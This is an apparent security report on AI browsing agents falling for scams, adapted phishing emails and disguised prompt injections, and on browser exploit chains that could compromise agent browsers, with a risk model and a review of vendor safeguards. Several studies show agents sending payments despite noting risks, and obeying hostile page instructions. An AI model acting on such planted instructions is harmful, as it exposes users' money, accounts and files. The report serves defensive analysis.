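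Agents fell for many scams that they were able to recognize. When the researchers asked them to judge whether each site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned paying a $150 rental deposit to a private individual, then sent the money. Agents often reasoned that the user had accepted the site's terms by asking for the purchase.

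Three models received one extra sentence in the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams and telling them to check before paying or sharing details. Across these models, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

### Phishing emails adapted to agents

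Unlike the hospital's employees, the agents in those two studies did not have to decide whether to open a link in an email. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) came closer to that situation by giving AI models an inbox to manage. The models saw each email's sender, subject, text and links, and could report, archive or ignore the email, reply to it, click on a link or provide information.

Tan and colleagues first tested six models on old phishing emails from public collections. The models caught every email and complied with none. For the next test, another AI model wrote new emails and revised its own instructions based on how each agent responded. These emails used only persuasion, with no hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 5 still caught every one. The tested versions of Qwen and Kimi missed many and often did what the attacker asked. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also missed many but complied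 less often.

The researchers combined what they had learned into one set of instructions for writing phishing emails and tested the resulting emails on nine more agents. Four agents caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five were much more resistant on average across the study's attacks. The tests were small (the percentages in several comparisons are consistent with about a dozen phishing emails per test), so the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

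Perfect results on old phishing emails are poor evidence that an agent is safe, because the emails may have been in the models' training data and attackers wrote them for people. Kohlbrenner, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington, says attacks on agents are to some extent the ones used on people, "but tailored for machines."

Hostile links can reach agents through workplace chat as well as email. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. In one attack, a link appears in a public Slack channel, and someone who appears to be a colleague vouches for it in a private message. The agent reads both messages, opens the link and downloads malware.

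Agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit had the highest failure rate, 55.7%, when outsiders planted malicious content or tampered with the agents' tools. Claude Code was the most robust agent, but attacks against it still succeeded about a quarter of the time. These figures cover many kinds of harm, and only some of the attacks involved a link.

### Advertisements, browser warnings and chains of links

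An agent can also reach a hostile page without anyone sending it a link. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led to a fake shop that imitated the supermarket chain ALDI. An agent looking for the television would have seen the same advertisement, but the ScamWorld tests started on the scam site, so they do not show how many agents would have clicked on it. *AdInject* (2025) examines advertising as a way to attack web agents directly.

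Browser warnings would have stopped few of the visits in these examples. Safe Browsing was active in Comet during Guardio's tests, but it flagged neither the fake Walmart store nor the Wells Fargo phishing site. LayerX compared the phishing protection built into several browsers and found that Microsoft Edge did best, with 54% accuracy, while Comet and Genspark were far behind. LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in showing that built-in protection is inadequate.

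There is less evidence about what an agent does when a warning does appear. Ukani and colleagues saw one agent click through a certificate warning to finish its task, but one case is not enough to estimate how often agents do this.

Agents that do research follow many links in succession, which attackers can also exploit. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports tests in which agents searched for academic papers and could look up each paper's references. The researchers planted fake papers that cited each other. The table shows how often each model followed these citations and how much of its effort it then wasted.

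| Model | Runs in which it followed the fake papers | Share of its tool calls spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 96.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 | 5.6% | 5.4% |

A model that looked up hardly any papers could have a low rate without being suspicious. These models are old, and they used a search tool instead of opening live web pages. Still, the results suggest that some agents would follow a chain of links from one attacker's page to the next.

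### Why the rates are hard to compare

The hospital study and AgentBait measured different things, so their rates of 12.7% and 67.5% don't show that agents are five times as gullible as people.

| Study | Where the test starts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | An email reaches an employee's inbox | Clicking on the link | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email |
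| Wu, Hong and colleagues | An agent is on a deceptive page | Planning the harmful action | 67.5% on average |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues | An agent is on a scam site | Taking the final step, such as paying | 11% to 35%, depending on the model |
| Tan and colleagues | An agent reads an email | Clicking, giving information or drafting an unsafe reply | 0% for six agents on old emails, over 45% for four of nine agents on adapted ones |

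The hospital's employees failed if they loaded a hostile page. By that standard, every agent in the AgentBait and ScamWorld tests failed, because the researchers had placed it on such a page. Many of the agents that ScamWorld counts as detecting a scam would have done so too late to avoid a browser exploit. A hospital employee who clicked might have recognized the fake page and closed it, which the agent studies would have counted as a success.

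The attacks also differed in difficulty, since Tan and colleagues tailored their emails to each agent's weaknesses, while the hospital's emails weren't tailored to individual employees. ScamWorld had no human participants, so its sites might deceive people more or less often than they deceived agents.

The software around a model also matters. According to *Harness Matters* (2026), the findings of existing studies are often tied to specific agents. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people's failure rate in phishing simulations is roughly 9% to 20%, while email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. The agents' figure is not a typical rate, because it comes from configurations that the researchers deliberately optimized to make the agents fail, but it shows how badly a developer's standing instructions can weaken an agent.

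For browser exploits, the most useful figure would be how often an agent opens hostile links it comes across during normal work. The closest measurement is probably Lee and colleagues' test, in which two agents often obeyed instructions on a page to open a web address. A fairer comparison of employees and agents would give both the same inbox and search results and count the hostile pages each loaded.

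### What makes people and agents stop

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) warns that a disguise that fools a person may not work the same way on an AI recipient, which responds to text, metadata and the behavior of the service it is dealing with.

Requests for secrets are the clearest warning sign for agents. They had the lowest success rate of AgentBait's four types of request and rarely succeeded in ScamWorld. Urgency was the least effective of AgentBait's five kinds of persuasion, and Tan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to catch emails that used it.

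Agents are much less suspicious of a request that seems to continue existing work. One of Tan and colleagues' emails thanked the recipient for an update on a data migration, mentioned a meeting on Thursday and asked for an access token needed to finish the job. The researchers tested how much this approach mattered by changing the instructions for writing the emails.

| How the emails tried to persuade | Caught by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Caught by GPT-5.4 |
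|---|---|---|
| Original approach, including the continuation of existing work | 67% | 25% |
| Same approach without the continuation of existing work | 92% | 58% |
| Authority and urgency in place of the continuation | 100% | 100% |

The evidence on appeals to authority is less consistent. In AgentBait, impersonating a trusted organization or person was among the most effective tactics, and removing words such as "official" and "government" lowered the success rate by 14.3%. In Tan and colleagues' emails, signs of authority made agents more likely to notice the attack. The newer models may have learned to distrust such claims, or agents may treat an official notice on a web page differently from one in an email.

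The user's task matters a lot in payment scams. Chen and colleagues found that agents were relatively hard to manipulate in payment and shopping services, but the agents in ScamWorld paid scammers fairly often. Users in ScamWorld had usually asked for a purchase or another transaction, so paying looked like part of the task.

The hospital's results for people are similar in that the emails about passwords and accounts resembled well-known scams and got few clicks, unlike the ones about vacation and clothing, which looked like ordinary office business. People have been told for years to check a web address before trusting a page, but agents in ScamWorld seldom relied on the address. Only 3.2% of their warnings cited it alone, and hiding it from them had little effect.

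An exploit page doesn't have to show any of these warning signs. BlueMoon's fake think tank site, for example, did not ask visitors for a password or payment. An agent that never gives away a secret could therefore still open such a page. Stopping partway through a task may not help either. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits often carried out a harmful action before refusing it.

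### How many pages, and who chooses them

An agent with a lower error rate than a person can still run into more attacks if it opens more pages. A person comparing prices may look at a few shops, while an agent could check dozens. But agents do not always browse widely. In ScamWorld, they averaged only 2.6 to 3.5 actions per task. When the researchers told two of the models that they could consult other websites to verify the current one, neither did so in 100 attempts. An agent that stays on one site opens fewer hostile pages but also misses evidence elsewhere that the site is a fraud.

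Exposure to hostile links depends as much on who chooses the pages as on how many are visited. The hospital's employees had to judge links sent to them. An agent that does not read its user's messages will never see the links that attackers send to that user, and most of the spyware and espionage campaigns of 2025 and 2026 depended on such links. In this respect, an agent that only looks up public information may be safer than its user. Restricting the agent to approved sites reduces the exposure further, unless an attacker has compromised one of them.

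An agent that manages an inbox may read every message, including many that a busy person would delete unread or never notice. Its user also loses the chance to spot the fraud. In Guardio's phishing test, the user never saw the odd sender address. They saw only a login page that their own assistant had opened, which probably made the page seem more trustworthy.

### When many agents make the same mistake

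People differ in which phishing emails they fall for. Even the most successful email at the hospital got clicks from only 31% of its recipients. An attacker who emails 1,000 employees with a click rate of 10% can expect about 100 clicks. Sending the same email to 1,000 copies of one agent might produce almost no clicks or almost 1,000, even if the agent also clicks on 10% of all phishing emails.

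Guardio argues that scammers will no longer have to deceive millions of people, because they can develop a trick against one AI model and reuse it on everyone who uses that model. They can also practice in private until the trick works, whereas a spy who practices on a person usually gets only one or two attempts before the target becomes suspicious. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports that, in a later test, Guardio led Comet into a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting the way the browser reasons about its actions.

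Copies of the same agent can behave differently. Comet bought the fake Apple Watch in some of Guardio's runs and refused in others, even though the page and request were the same. Users also give their agents different tasks and instructions. ScamWorld gave each agent only one attempt per task, so it cannot show how consistent the agents were.

Different models vary more. On 105 of the ScamWorld tasks, models had the same main concern about a site but disagreed on whether to continue. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the choice of model mattered more than which agent the attacker had practiced on. A company whose employees all use the same agent therefore depends heavily on that one choice. If it uses several models, a single trick is less likely to work on all of them, but at least one is more likely to be vulnerable.

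Because agents are similar to one another, they are also easier to correct. Months of training lowered the failure rate of the hospital's employees by 1.7 percentage points, while one added sentence lowered the deception rate of three AI models by 24 points in ScamWorld. The two rates measure different failures, but a company can add a sentence to every agent's instructions in one day, and agents will not skip it the way employees can skip training.

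## What the cases share and what threat models should assume

Opening a hostile page harms an agent only if the attacker's server sends an exploit that works on the agent's browser. Some of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 worked only on iPhones with old software, while others worked on the newest version of Chrome.

### Five attacks compared

| Attack | Route to the visitor | Action needed | Visitor check | Patches at the time | Device required |
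|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueMoon | Link in an email | Open the link | Version of Windows | Chrome fixes public but not yet released, no Windows fix | Windows 10, early Windows 11, or Windows Server 2019 or 2022 |
| ForumTroll | Personal link in an email | Open the link | Calculation on the graphics processor | No fix for the sandbox escape, first flaw unknown | Windows |
| Coruna | Hidden frame on hacked sites and scam sites | Open the site | Real iPhone, version of iOS, no Lockdown Mode or private browsing, location in Ukraine | Fixed in the latest iOS | iPhone with iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 |
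| DarkSword | Hidden frame on hacked sites, fake Snapchat site | Open the site | From the version of iOS to a detailed test for Safari | Three of six flaws unpatched when first exploited | iPhone with iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| Aladdin | Advertisement on an ordinary site | View the advertisement, or click on it | Target's IP address | Unknown | Phone |

In the first four attacks, the visitor did not have to do anything after the page opened. An agent that asks its user for approval before it pays or sends a message would therefore have asked too late or not at all.

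The checks examined the visitor's device or connection, and none is known to have tested for human behavior. Even ForumTroll's check, which Kaspersky thinks was mainly meant to keep out email scanners, measured only a feature of the browser. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that any attackers considered AI agents, as targets or as visitors to avoid.

Updating would have stopped Coruna and probably limited DarkSword, but it would not have helped the first victims of BlueMoon or ForumTroll.

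Each exploit chain that researchers recovered depended on a particular operating system. The other browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues describe were just as specialized. One exploited the part of Android that runs apps, and others exploited graphics software for the Qualcomm and Mali chips in many Android phones. An attacker who wanted to take over an AI company's Linux servers would have needed a different escape.

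### Which agents would have been exposed?

The table below compares a remote agent with one running in the user's own browser. Its judgments are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody is known to have tested these exploits on agents. They assume the agent opened the page while the exploit was there.

| Attack | Agent in a remote browser | Agent in the user's own browser |
|---|---|---|
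| BlueMoon | Probably safe on Linux, probably exposed on Windows Server 2019 or 2022 | Probably exposed, but on newer Windows 11 only the renderer |
| ForumTroll | Probably safe | Probably exposed on Windows |
| Coruna | Safe | Safe on a computer, possibly exposed on an old iPhone |
| DarkSword | Safe | Safe on a computer, possibly exposed on an iPhone |
| Aladdin | Probably safe | Possibly exposed on a phone |

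On Linux, BlueMoon's two V8 exploits might have worked, but the code they ran next was a Windows library that Linux cannot load, so the page would most likely have crashed. But a company that ran its agents on those versions of Windows Server, which is used mainly in data centers, could have lost control of the whole server to an attack designed for office computers.

The iPhone kits would not have harmed the desktop agents that most researchers have studied. But attackers put the kits on sites such as a court's website, which an agent might well open to look up a hearing, and the next exploit there could target Chrome.

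*Mind the Web* also describes local clean-browser agents, which start a new browser on the user's computer without the user's cookies or saved passwords. These agents fall between the two columns. If ForumTroll's exploit had reached one on Windows, the attackers would have found no login cookies in the new browser. But LeetAgent, the spyware they installed, searched the computer for documents and recorded keystrokes, so the user would still have lost much the same files and passwords. A clean browser protects accounts from an attacker confined to the renderer but does little against one who has escaped the sandbox.

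### No public case against an agent

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an attacker taking over a browsing agent's browser through a memory error. The closest evidence comes from researchers. Lee and colleagues did so in a laboratory using known flaws, and OX Security crashed an AI code editor with another known flaw. HoneyMonkey and Google's scanners show that automated browsers get infected in large numbers when they open enough hostile pages, but those browsers had deliberately been left unpatched.

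The lack of cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is weakened because people are unlikely to notice them. A provider that deletes each remote browser after a task also deletes most traces of an infection, and it may not publish what it finds. On a user's own computer, an investigator who found spyware and a malicious link in the browser's history might not be able to tell whether the person or the agent had opened the link.

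Attackers may also have had little reason to look for browsing agents. The spies behind BlueMoon and ForumTroll wanted access to particular organizations, and ordinary employees were already opening their links.

### Exploited Chrome flaws in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Google patched eight Chrome flaws that attackers had already exploited, including ForumTroll's sandbox escape. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had patched eight more in 2026 by 10 November, which works out to about one every 39 days.

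The 2026 flaws were in several parts of the browser. April's was in Chrome's graphics code. In June, CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, noted an emergency update for another, CVE-2026-11645. BlueMoon's type confusion was the sixth Chrome zero-day exploited that year, as Underhill (2026) also reports in *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*. The kit's V8 sandbox escape was presumably the seventh. Google fixed it on 8 September in an update that repaired 230 flaws, according to Markovic (2026) in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*. The eighth was a use-after-free in the code that handles XML, a format for structured data. Google received an anonymous report of it on 6 November.

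These totals count flaws, not attacks. BlueMoon accounts for two of the eight in 2026, and at least four groups used it. The totals also include a flaw only if someone catches an exploit and identifies the flaw it uses. Kaspersky never recovered the exploit that began the ForumTroll attack, so nobody can say whether the flaw behind it is among the eight for 2025.

Charrier and colleagues count 90 zero-days in all products in 2025 and attribute less than 10% of them to browsers. That is at most eight, and attackers exploited flaws in Safari as well as Chrome that year, so the researchers probably put some of the Chrome flaws in another category, such as graphics software. By their count, browser zero-days have fallen well below the levels of 2021 and 2022. They see this as a sign that browsers have become harder to exploit, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

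### What published threat models leave out

Most research on the security of browsing agents assumes that the browser itself works correctly. *Mind the Web*, for example, assumes an attacker who can post comments, buy advertisements and alter shared documents, but cannot run arbitrary code, hijack browser sessions or see the agent's exchanges with its model.

Even with these limits, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against four agents, depending on the type of harm. They worked by disguising instructions as help with the user's task, such as a fake system note that recommends visiting another website for a more complete analysis. In the paper's threat model, opening that website is only a step toward later harm. If the site carried a working browser exploit, opening it would complete the attack.

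Advertisements show the same gap. The attacker in *Mind the Web* uses them to show text to the model, while Intellexa wanted to use them to deliver exploits. An attacker who controls the renderer may also break the paper's other assumptions, since Lee and colleagues used that control to read an agent's chat history and act in the user's accounts.

Cohen (2025), who built a tool that tests AI browsers for prompt injection, also describes an attacker who exploits no browser flaw. Cohen had an AI model write hostile pages and revise them based on how the agent reacted. Every product blocked the simple attacks, but by the tenth round of revisions even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases. A test counted as a failure if the agent took a forbidden action, such as clicking a hidden link, which would be enough for a one-click exploit.

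Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) has a similar focus. It calls indirect prompt injection, which arrives through content the agent reads, the "primary new threat" to agentic browsers. Chrome's design hides frames from the model if they come from sites unrelated to the task. As described, this controls what the model sees but does not stop the browser from loading the frames. The invisible frame on BlueMoon's fake think tank site could therefore have run its exploit without the model receiving any of the frame's content.

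These limits are reasonable. Memory errors are an old problem, and Chromium already has a separate threat model for compromised renderers. Parker's word "new" reflects this division of labor. Prompt injection exists only because of the agent, so researchers who study agents concentrate on it. They can also test it with a web page and a few hours' work, whereas a realistic exploit test requires a zero-day or an outdated browser.

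Excluding code execution also makes a successful attack more alarming. If someone who can only post a comment can steal a user's data, an attacker with an exploit can presumably do at least as much. But a test that includes only comments can't show that an agent is safe, only that it is unsafe, because a defense that stops every hostile comment may still fail against native code.

Browser exploits are rare enough to rank below other threats, but a threat model should not assume that they never happen. Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 were in business software and equipment, such as firewalls, so a company might reasonably worry about those first. Prompt injection is also far easier to attempt, and probably deserves most of the work that is specific to agents. The case for including browser exploits is strongest when the agent reads messages from strangers or works on a computer that holds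 valuable files.

### Assumptions that the cases contradict

The example threat model for an agent that searches for flights assumed that an updated browser, a working sandbox and well-known websites would keep the user safe. The cases suggest more cautious assumptions.

| Common assumption | Evidence against it | More cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An updated browser is safe | BlueMoon worked on the newest Chrome for six days | A page can sometimes take over the renderer of an updated browser |
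| Well-known sites are safe to open | A Ukrainian court's website carried both Coruna and DarkSword | Any site may carry an exploit for a time |
| The sandbox protects everything of value | Lee and colleagues used agents' access to other sites from inside it | An attacker in the renderer may be able to use the agent's accounts |
| A page that looks normal has done no harm | BlueMoon's fake think tank site showed the real site's content | The text an agent reads does not show which scripts the page ran |
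| Attackers' checks will exclude agents | The known checks tested the device or connection | An agent in an ordinary browser gets the same exploit as a person |

These assumptions cover what could happen but not how likely it is, which depends partly on how many pages the agent opens.

### The chance of a compromise over many pages

A page compromises an agent's browser only if the page or one of its frames or advertisements carries an exploit, the server sends that exploit to the agent, and the browser is vulnerable to it.

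Let h be the share of opened pages that carry an exploit, s the chance that such a page serves the exploit to this visitor, and v the chance that the browser is vulnerable to an exploit it receives. The chance that one page compromises the browser is then hsv, and the chance that it does not is 1 − hsv.

If every page is an independent risk, the chance of opening n pages safely is (1 − hsv)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

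1 − (1 − hsv)^n

If one page in 100,000 carries an exploit, such pages serve it to one visitor in ten, and the browser is vulnerable to one in ten of the exploits it receives, then hsv is one in ten million. These figures are only illustrative, because no current study measures them.

An agent that opens 100 pages a day (36,500 a year) has a yearly risk of about 0.4%. At 10,000 pages a day, the yearly risk is about 31%. The table shows how these risks change if hsv is ten times lower or higher.

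| Pages opened a day | hsv of 1 in 100 million | hsv of 1 in 10 million | hsv of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 31% | 97% |

While the risk is small, opening ten times as many pages means about ten times the risk. An outdated browser also raises the risk. If an agent's browser were vulnerable to every exploit it received instead of one in ten, hsv would rise from one in ten million to one in a million. An agent opening 100 pages a day in that browser would face the same risk as one opening 1,000 a day in an updated browser.

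The formula does not measure the damage from a compromise. An organization that opens 10,000 pages a day has a 31% chance of at least one compromise, whether it uses a single crawler or 100 employees' agents that open 100 pages each. But the crawler may have nothing worth stealing, while each employee's agent may have access to email and files.

### Why the pages are not independent

Real attacks are less evenly spread than in the formula because spies choose their targets. A few people's agents face a high risk from spies, and most face almost none.

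Suppose that one agent in 10,000 belongs to a target and faces a risk of one in 1,000 from each page, while the other agents face none. The average risk is still one in ten million per page. At 100 pages a day, the target's agent is almost certain to be compromised within a year. Only 0.01% of agents are compromised, compared with the 0.4% that the formula gives. The average therefore overstates the risk for most people and badly understates it for a journalist or a defense contractor.

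Running identical browsers also creates a risk that every agent is compromised at once. Suppose 1,000 agents open the same hacked news site, and each browser has a 1% chance of being vulnerable. If the vulnerabilities were independent, about ten agents would be compromised, and the chance of at least one compromise would be over 99.9%. If all 1,000 run the same version on the same system, there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of compromised agents is ten in both cases, but a company might survive ten infected machines much more easily than 1,000.

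Using browsers from several companies reduces this risk less than it might seem. The News International's *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026) reports that other Chromium-based browsers shared Chrome's exposure to BlueMoon's V8 sandbox escape. Using different operating systems might help more, since sandbox escapes tend to work on only one.

Attackers also tend to act at the same time. At least four groups began using nearly identical BlueMoon code between 28 August and 3 September, the day Chrome's first fix reached users. Exploit pages can therefore become more common just when browsers are vulnerable.

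Multiplying yearly averages underestimates the risk if attackers are more active when the browser is vulnerable. Suppose that a browser is vulnerable on 10% of days and that attackers post exploit pages only on those days. The browser would then be vulnerable every time it loaded an exploit page, and the true risk would be ten times the product of the two averages. The value of v must therefore be the chance that the browser is vulnerable on the day it encounters the exploit.

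An agent that checks the same 20 websites every hour opens 480 pages a day, but the risks of those visits are correlated, because sites that are clean in the morning will probably still be clean at noon. If an attacker alters one of them, the agent will visit it within the hour and again every hour until someone removes the exploit.

The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of using an agent than for predicting how many agents will be compromised. For example, when the risk is small, halving the number of pages reduces it by about as much as halving v.

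### Is an agent a "user"?

Security advisories label most browser flaws "user interaction required" because a person has to open the page. If an agent opens it instead, the label may be misleading. Under CVSS 3.1, changing "required" to "none" would raise the rating of BlueMoon's first flaw from "high" to "critical". An organization that installs critical fixes first might then update its agents' browsers sooner.

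The argument for "none" is clearest for an agent that handles email as it arrives. The attacker sends a message, the agent opens the link, and the exploit runs while the user is asleep. To the attacker, this is much like a zero-click attack on a messaging app. Labeling the interaction "required" would imply that a careful person could have prevented the attack, but nobody had the opportunity.

The argument against it is that the attacker still cannot trigger the flaw at will. An attacker can send data to a server at any time, whereas an agent may ignore the link. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, caught every phishing email in Tan and colleagues' tests. The attack therefore depends on a decision by something other than the browser. An agent working on a user's task is also arguably a "user-initiated process", which FIRST's definition of user interaction covers.

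There is also a practical objection to rating user interaction as "none" for every flaw that an agent could trigger. Each flaw normally has one published base score, and most people who rely on it open their own web pages. The change would affect nearly all browser flaws, and the rating would no longer separate flaws that need a page visit from those that an attacker can exploit directly.

CVSS already lets organizations adjust a published score for their own systems, including the value for user interaction. A company could set that value to "none" for computers where an agent opens links from incoming messages. For an agent that searches the web only when asked, the "passive" value in version 4.0 seems a better fit, because the user starts the task but doesn't knowingly accept any danger.

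Even with a corrected label, severity ratings of single flaws can understate what an attacker can do with several. The News International reports that Google rated BlueMoon's V8 sandbox escape only "medium", even though attackers were already exploiting it. Such a flaw is of little use alone, but attackers can combine it with others. For deciding how quickly to update an agent's browser, news that attackers are exploiting a flaw is probably a better guide than its score.

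## Protecting a browser that an agent controls

Most of the safeguards that agent makers advertise protect against web pages that deceive the AI model, and they rely on the browser working as intended. An exploit chain like BlueMoon compromises the browser, so older measures, such as installing updates quickly and running the browser on a separate machine, offer more protection against it.

### How Chrome checks its agent

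In December 2025, Google described the safeguards for the Gemini agent it was adding to Chrome. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects it. Parker explains that the critic sees only information about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to revise its plan, and after several rejections the planner can return the task to the user.

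Chrome also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent may only read some sites but may also click and type on others. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act. When the planner tries to open a site not yet on the list, a version of the critic checks whether the site is relevant before the page loads. If the model generated the address, Chrome also checks that it is a known public address, since an invented one could carry private data to the site's owner.

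The agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. It also tries to ask before it buys something or sends a message. A classifier checks each page for prompt injection and can block any resulting actions.

These checks take time and sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and Google expected to adjust them to reduce the delays and interruptions. Google tests the design with automated attacks, according to Parker, who gives no success rates. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches.

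### Limits in other agents

Other companies combine similar measures in different ways.

| Agent | Accounts it can use | Limits on websites | Approval of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's existing logins | Companies can restrict it to approved domains | A classifier checks each action, and users can choose to approve actions themselves |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Only accounts the user signs in to there | Asks before opening a new site, by default | Asks before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse |
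| ChatGPT agent in Atlas | The user's logins, or none in logged-out mode | Pauses on some sensitive sites until the user is watching | No downloads, extensions or access to the computer's files |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests against attacks by people hired to break the system. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards. Probes, which scan web content for hidden instructions, lowered the success rate only to 16.7%. With newer probes and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

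Anthropic's classifier has more information than Chrome's critic. Its input can include the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety guidance. The image should help it classify an action, but also exposes it to any text a hostile page displays.

Comet, which works in the user's own browser, has fewer known points where it stops. Perplexity has said that users must approve commands that run on their computer, but the AI Agent Index found that Comet otherwise proceeds on its own once a task starts.

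OpenAI now lets its cloud browser sign in to websites. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's documentation once said the browser would not sign in to any. The user can enter a password in a secure form that keeps it from the model. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser then stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. The form protects the password well from a deceived model, but an attacker who took over the remote browser might be able to use the open session without the password.

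### Why an exploit gets past these checks

Safeguards against a model being deceived examine what the model reads and what it tries to do, but a browser exploit involves neither. The browser starts running a page's scripts as soon as the agent opens the page, before the agent's software has captured the text or a screenshot and sent it to the model. BlueMoon's scripts could finish running while the page displayed a loading screen, before the model had read anything worth filtering.

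After that, the attackers' code can send data to a server or start a program without the model proposing an action, so a critic has nothing to reject. User confirmation fails for the same reason. The agent's software pauses to display a confirmation box, but the attackers' code doesn't need to call that software. Once outside the sandbox, the attackers could even change the text in the box or approve the request themselves.

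According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent "cannot run code in the browser". This restricts the agent's own tools, but pages still run their scripts, so it doesn't block an exploit delivered in one of those scripts.

The W3C points out that a security check in the privileged browser process is not equivalent to one in a sandboxed content process, such as the renderer. An attacker who controls only the renderer can skip the checks that run there but not those in the browser process. If the browser process enforces the agent's list of sites, the list may still protect the user's email.

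A critic may be less useful once an attacker has compromised the renderer. It compares each action with what the user asked for, but Lee and colleagues showed that a compromised renderer could forge the user's request in several products. An action that served the forged request would look appropriate to the critic. If the attacker made the agent send an email, a confirmation box could still appear, and an alert user might refuse.

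The table shows which measures can still limit the harm as an attacker gains control. The entries are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | The model is deceived | The attacker controls the renderer | The attacker is outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and action-checking models | Yes | Only for actions the agent takes, and a forged request may fool them | No |
| User confirmation | Yes, if the user pays attention | Only for actions the agent takes | No |
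| Site limits in the browser process | Yes | Partly | No |
| A browser without the user's accounts | Yes | Yes | Little, if it runs on the user's computer |
| A disposable remote machine without accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also escapes the machine |

Checks on the model can still reduce the number of hostile pages an agent opens. Chrome's relevance check and Anthropic's classifier both run before the agent moves to a new website. But they judge whether the visit suits the task, so they may allow a visit to a watering hole or a convincing fake site that does.

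### Faster updates

An update stops the chain at its first exploit if Google has fixed the flaw and the fix has reached the browser. Chrome's move to a two-week release cycle for major versions on 8 September 2026 should help. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) says that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also adopting faster cycles.

Even with a two-week release cycle, a fix can take more than two weeks to arrive. When Chrome 153 came out on 8 September, version 154 was already in beta testing and due for release on 22 September. A fix that entered the public code on 8 September would have been too late for 154 unless Google specially copied it into that version. On the same schedule, version 155 would follow on 6 October, 28 days after the fix became public, which is about as long as BlueMoon's first flaw was public (27 days).

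It therefore matters more how quickly Google copies fixes into the version people already have. Google copies them according to each flaw's severity, and has released these security updates about once a week. The fix for BlueMoon's first flaw must have missed several of these updates. In July 2026, a month before the attacks, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) announced a trial of two security releases a week.

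The number of fixes to deliver has also grown. Google, using AI to find and repair flaws, fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. One flaw its AI tools found had been in the code for over 13 years and let a compromised renderer get the browser process to read local files. Removing such flaws makes an exploit chain harder to build, but attackers can learn where to look from any public fix that users don't yet have.

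Chrome has to restart to apply a downloaded update, so an agent that keeps the browser open for days could leave it outdated. Companies can force a restart after a deadline. On Macs, Chrome 150 and later restart automatically if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace the renderer and other background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. A machine that starts fresh for each task avoids the problem if its owner keeps the installed browser current.

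Faster updates interrupt work and leave less time to test new versions. Organizations that need more time can use Chrome's Extended Stable channel, which gets a new major version every eight weeks. Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* says this channel is also for companies that build Chromium into their own products, so some makers of AI browsers may stay on the slower schedule. Several agents and AI code editors have already fallen months behind.

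### Switching off the just-in-time compiler

Turning off V8's optimizing compilers would probably have stopped BlueMoon before the fix arrived. Proofpoint traces the first flaw it exploited to an assumption about sorting shared by two of those compilers, Maglev and TurboFan. With both off, V8 would have used its general sorting routine, and the exploit's first step should have failed.

Chrome has a setting that turns off JavaScript optimization, with exceptions for chosen sites. Apple's Lockdown Mode disables just-in-time compilation. Both measures slow complex pages such as online maps and spreadsheets. The delay may matter less for an agent than for a person, since an agent often waits several seconds for its model between actions. A company could leave optimization off for unfamiliar sites and allow it on the few demanding ones its agents use every day.

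The setting protects against only some exploits. It does not cover two of the Chrome flaws exploited in 2026, one in graphics code and one in the code that handles XML. It also would not have prevented ForumTroll's sandbox escape, which used a logic error.

### Blocking advertisements

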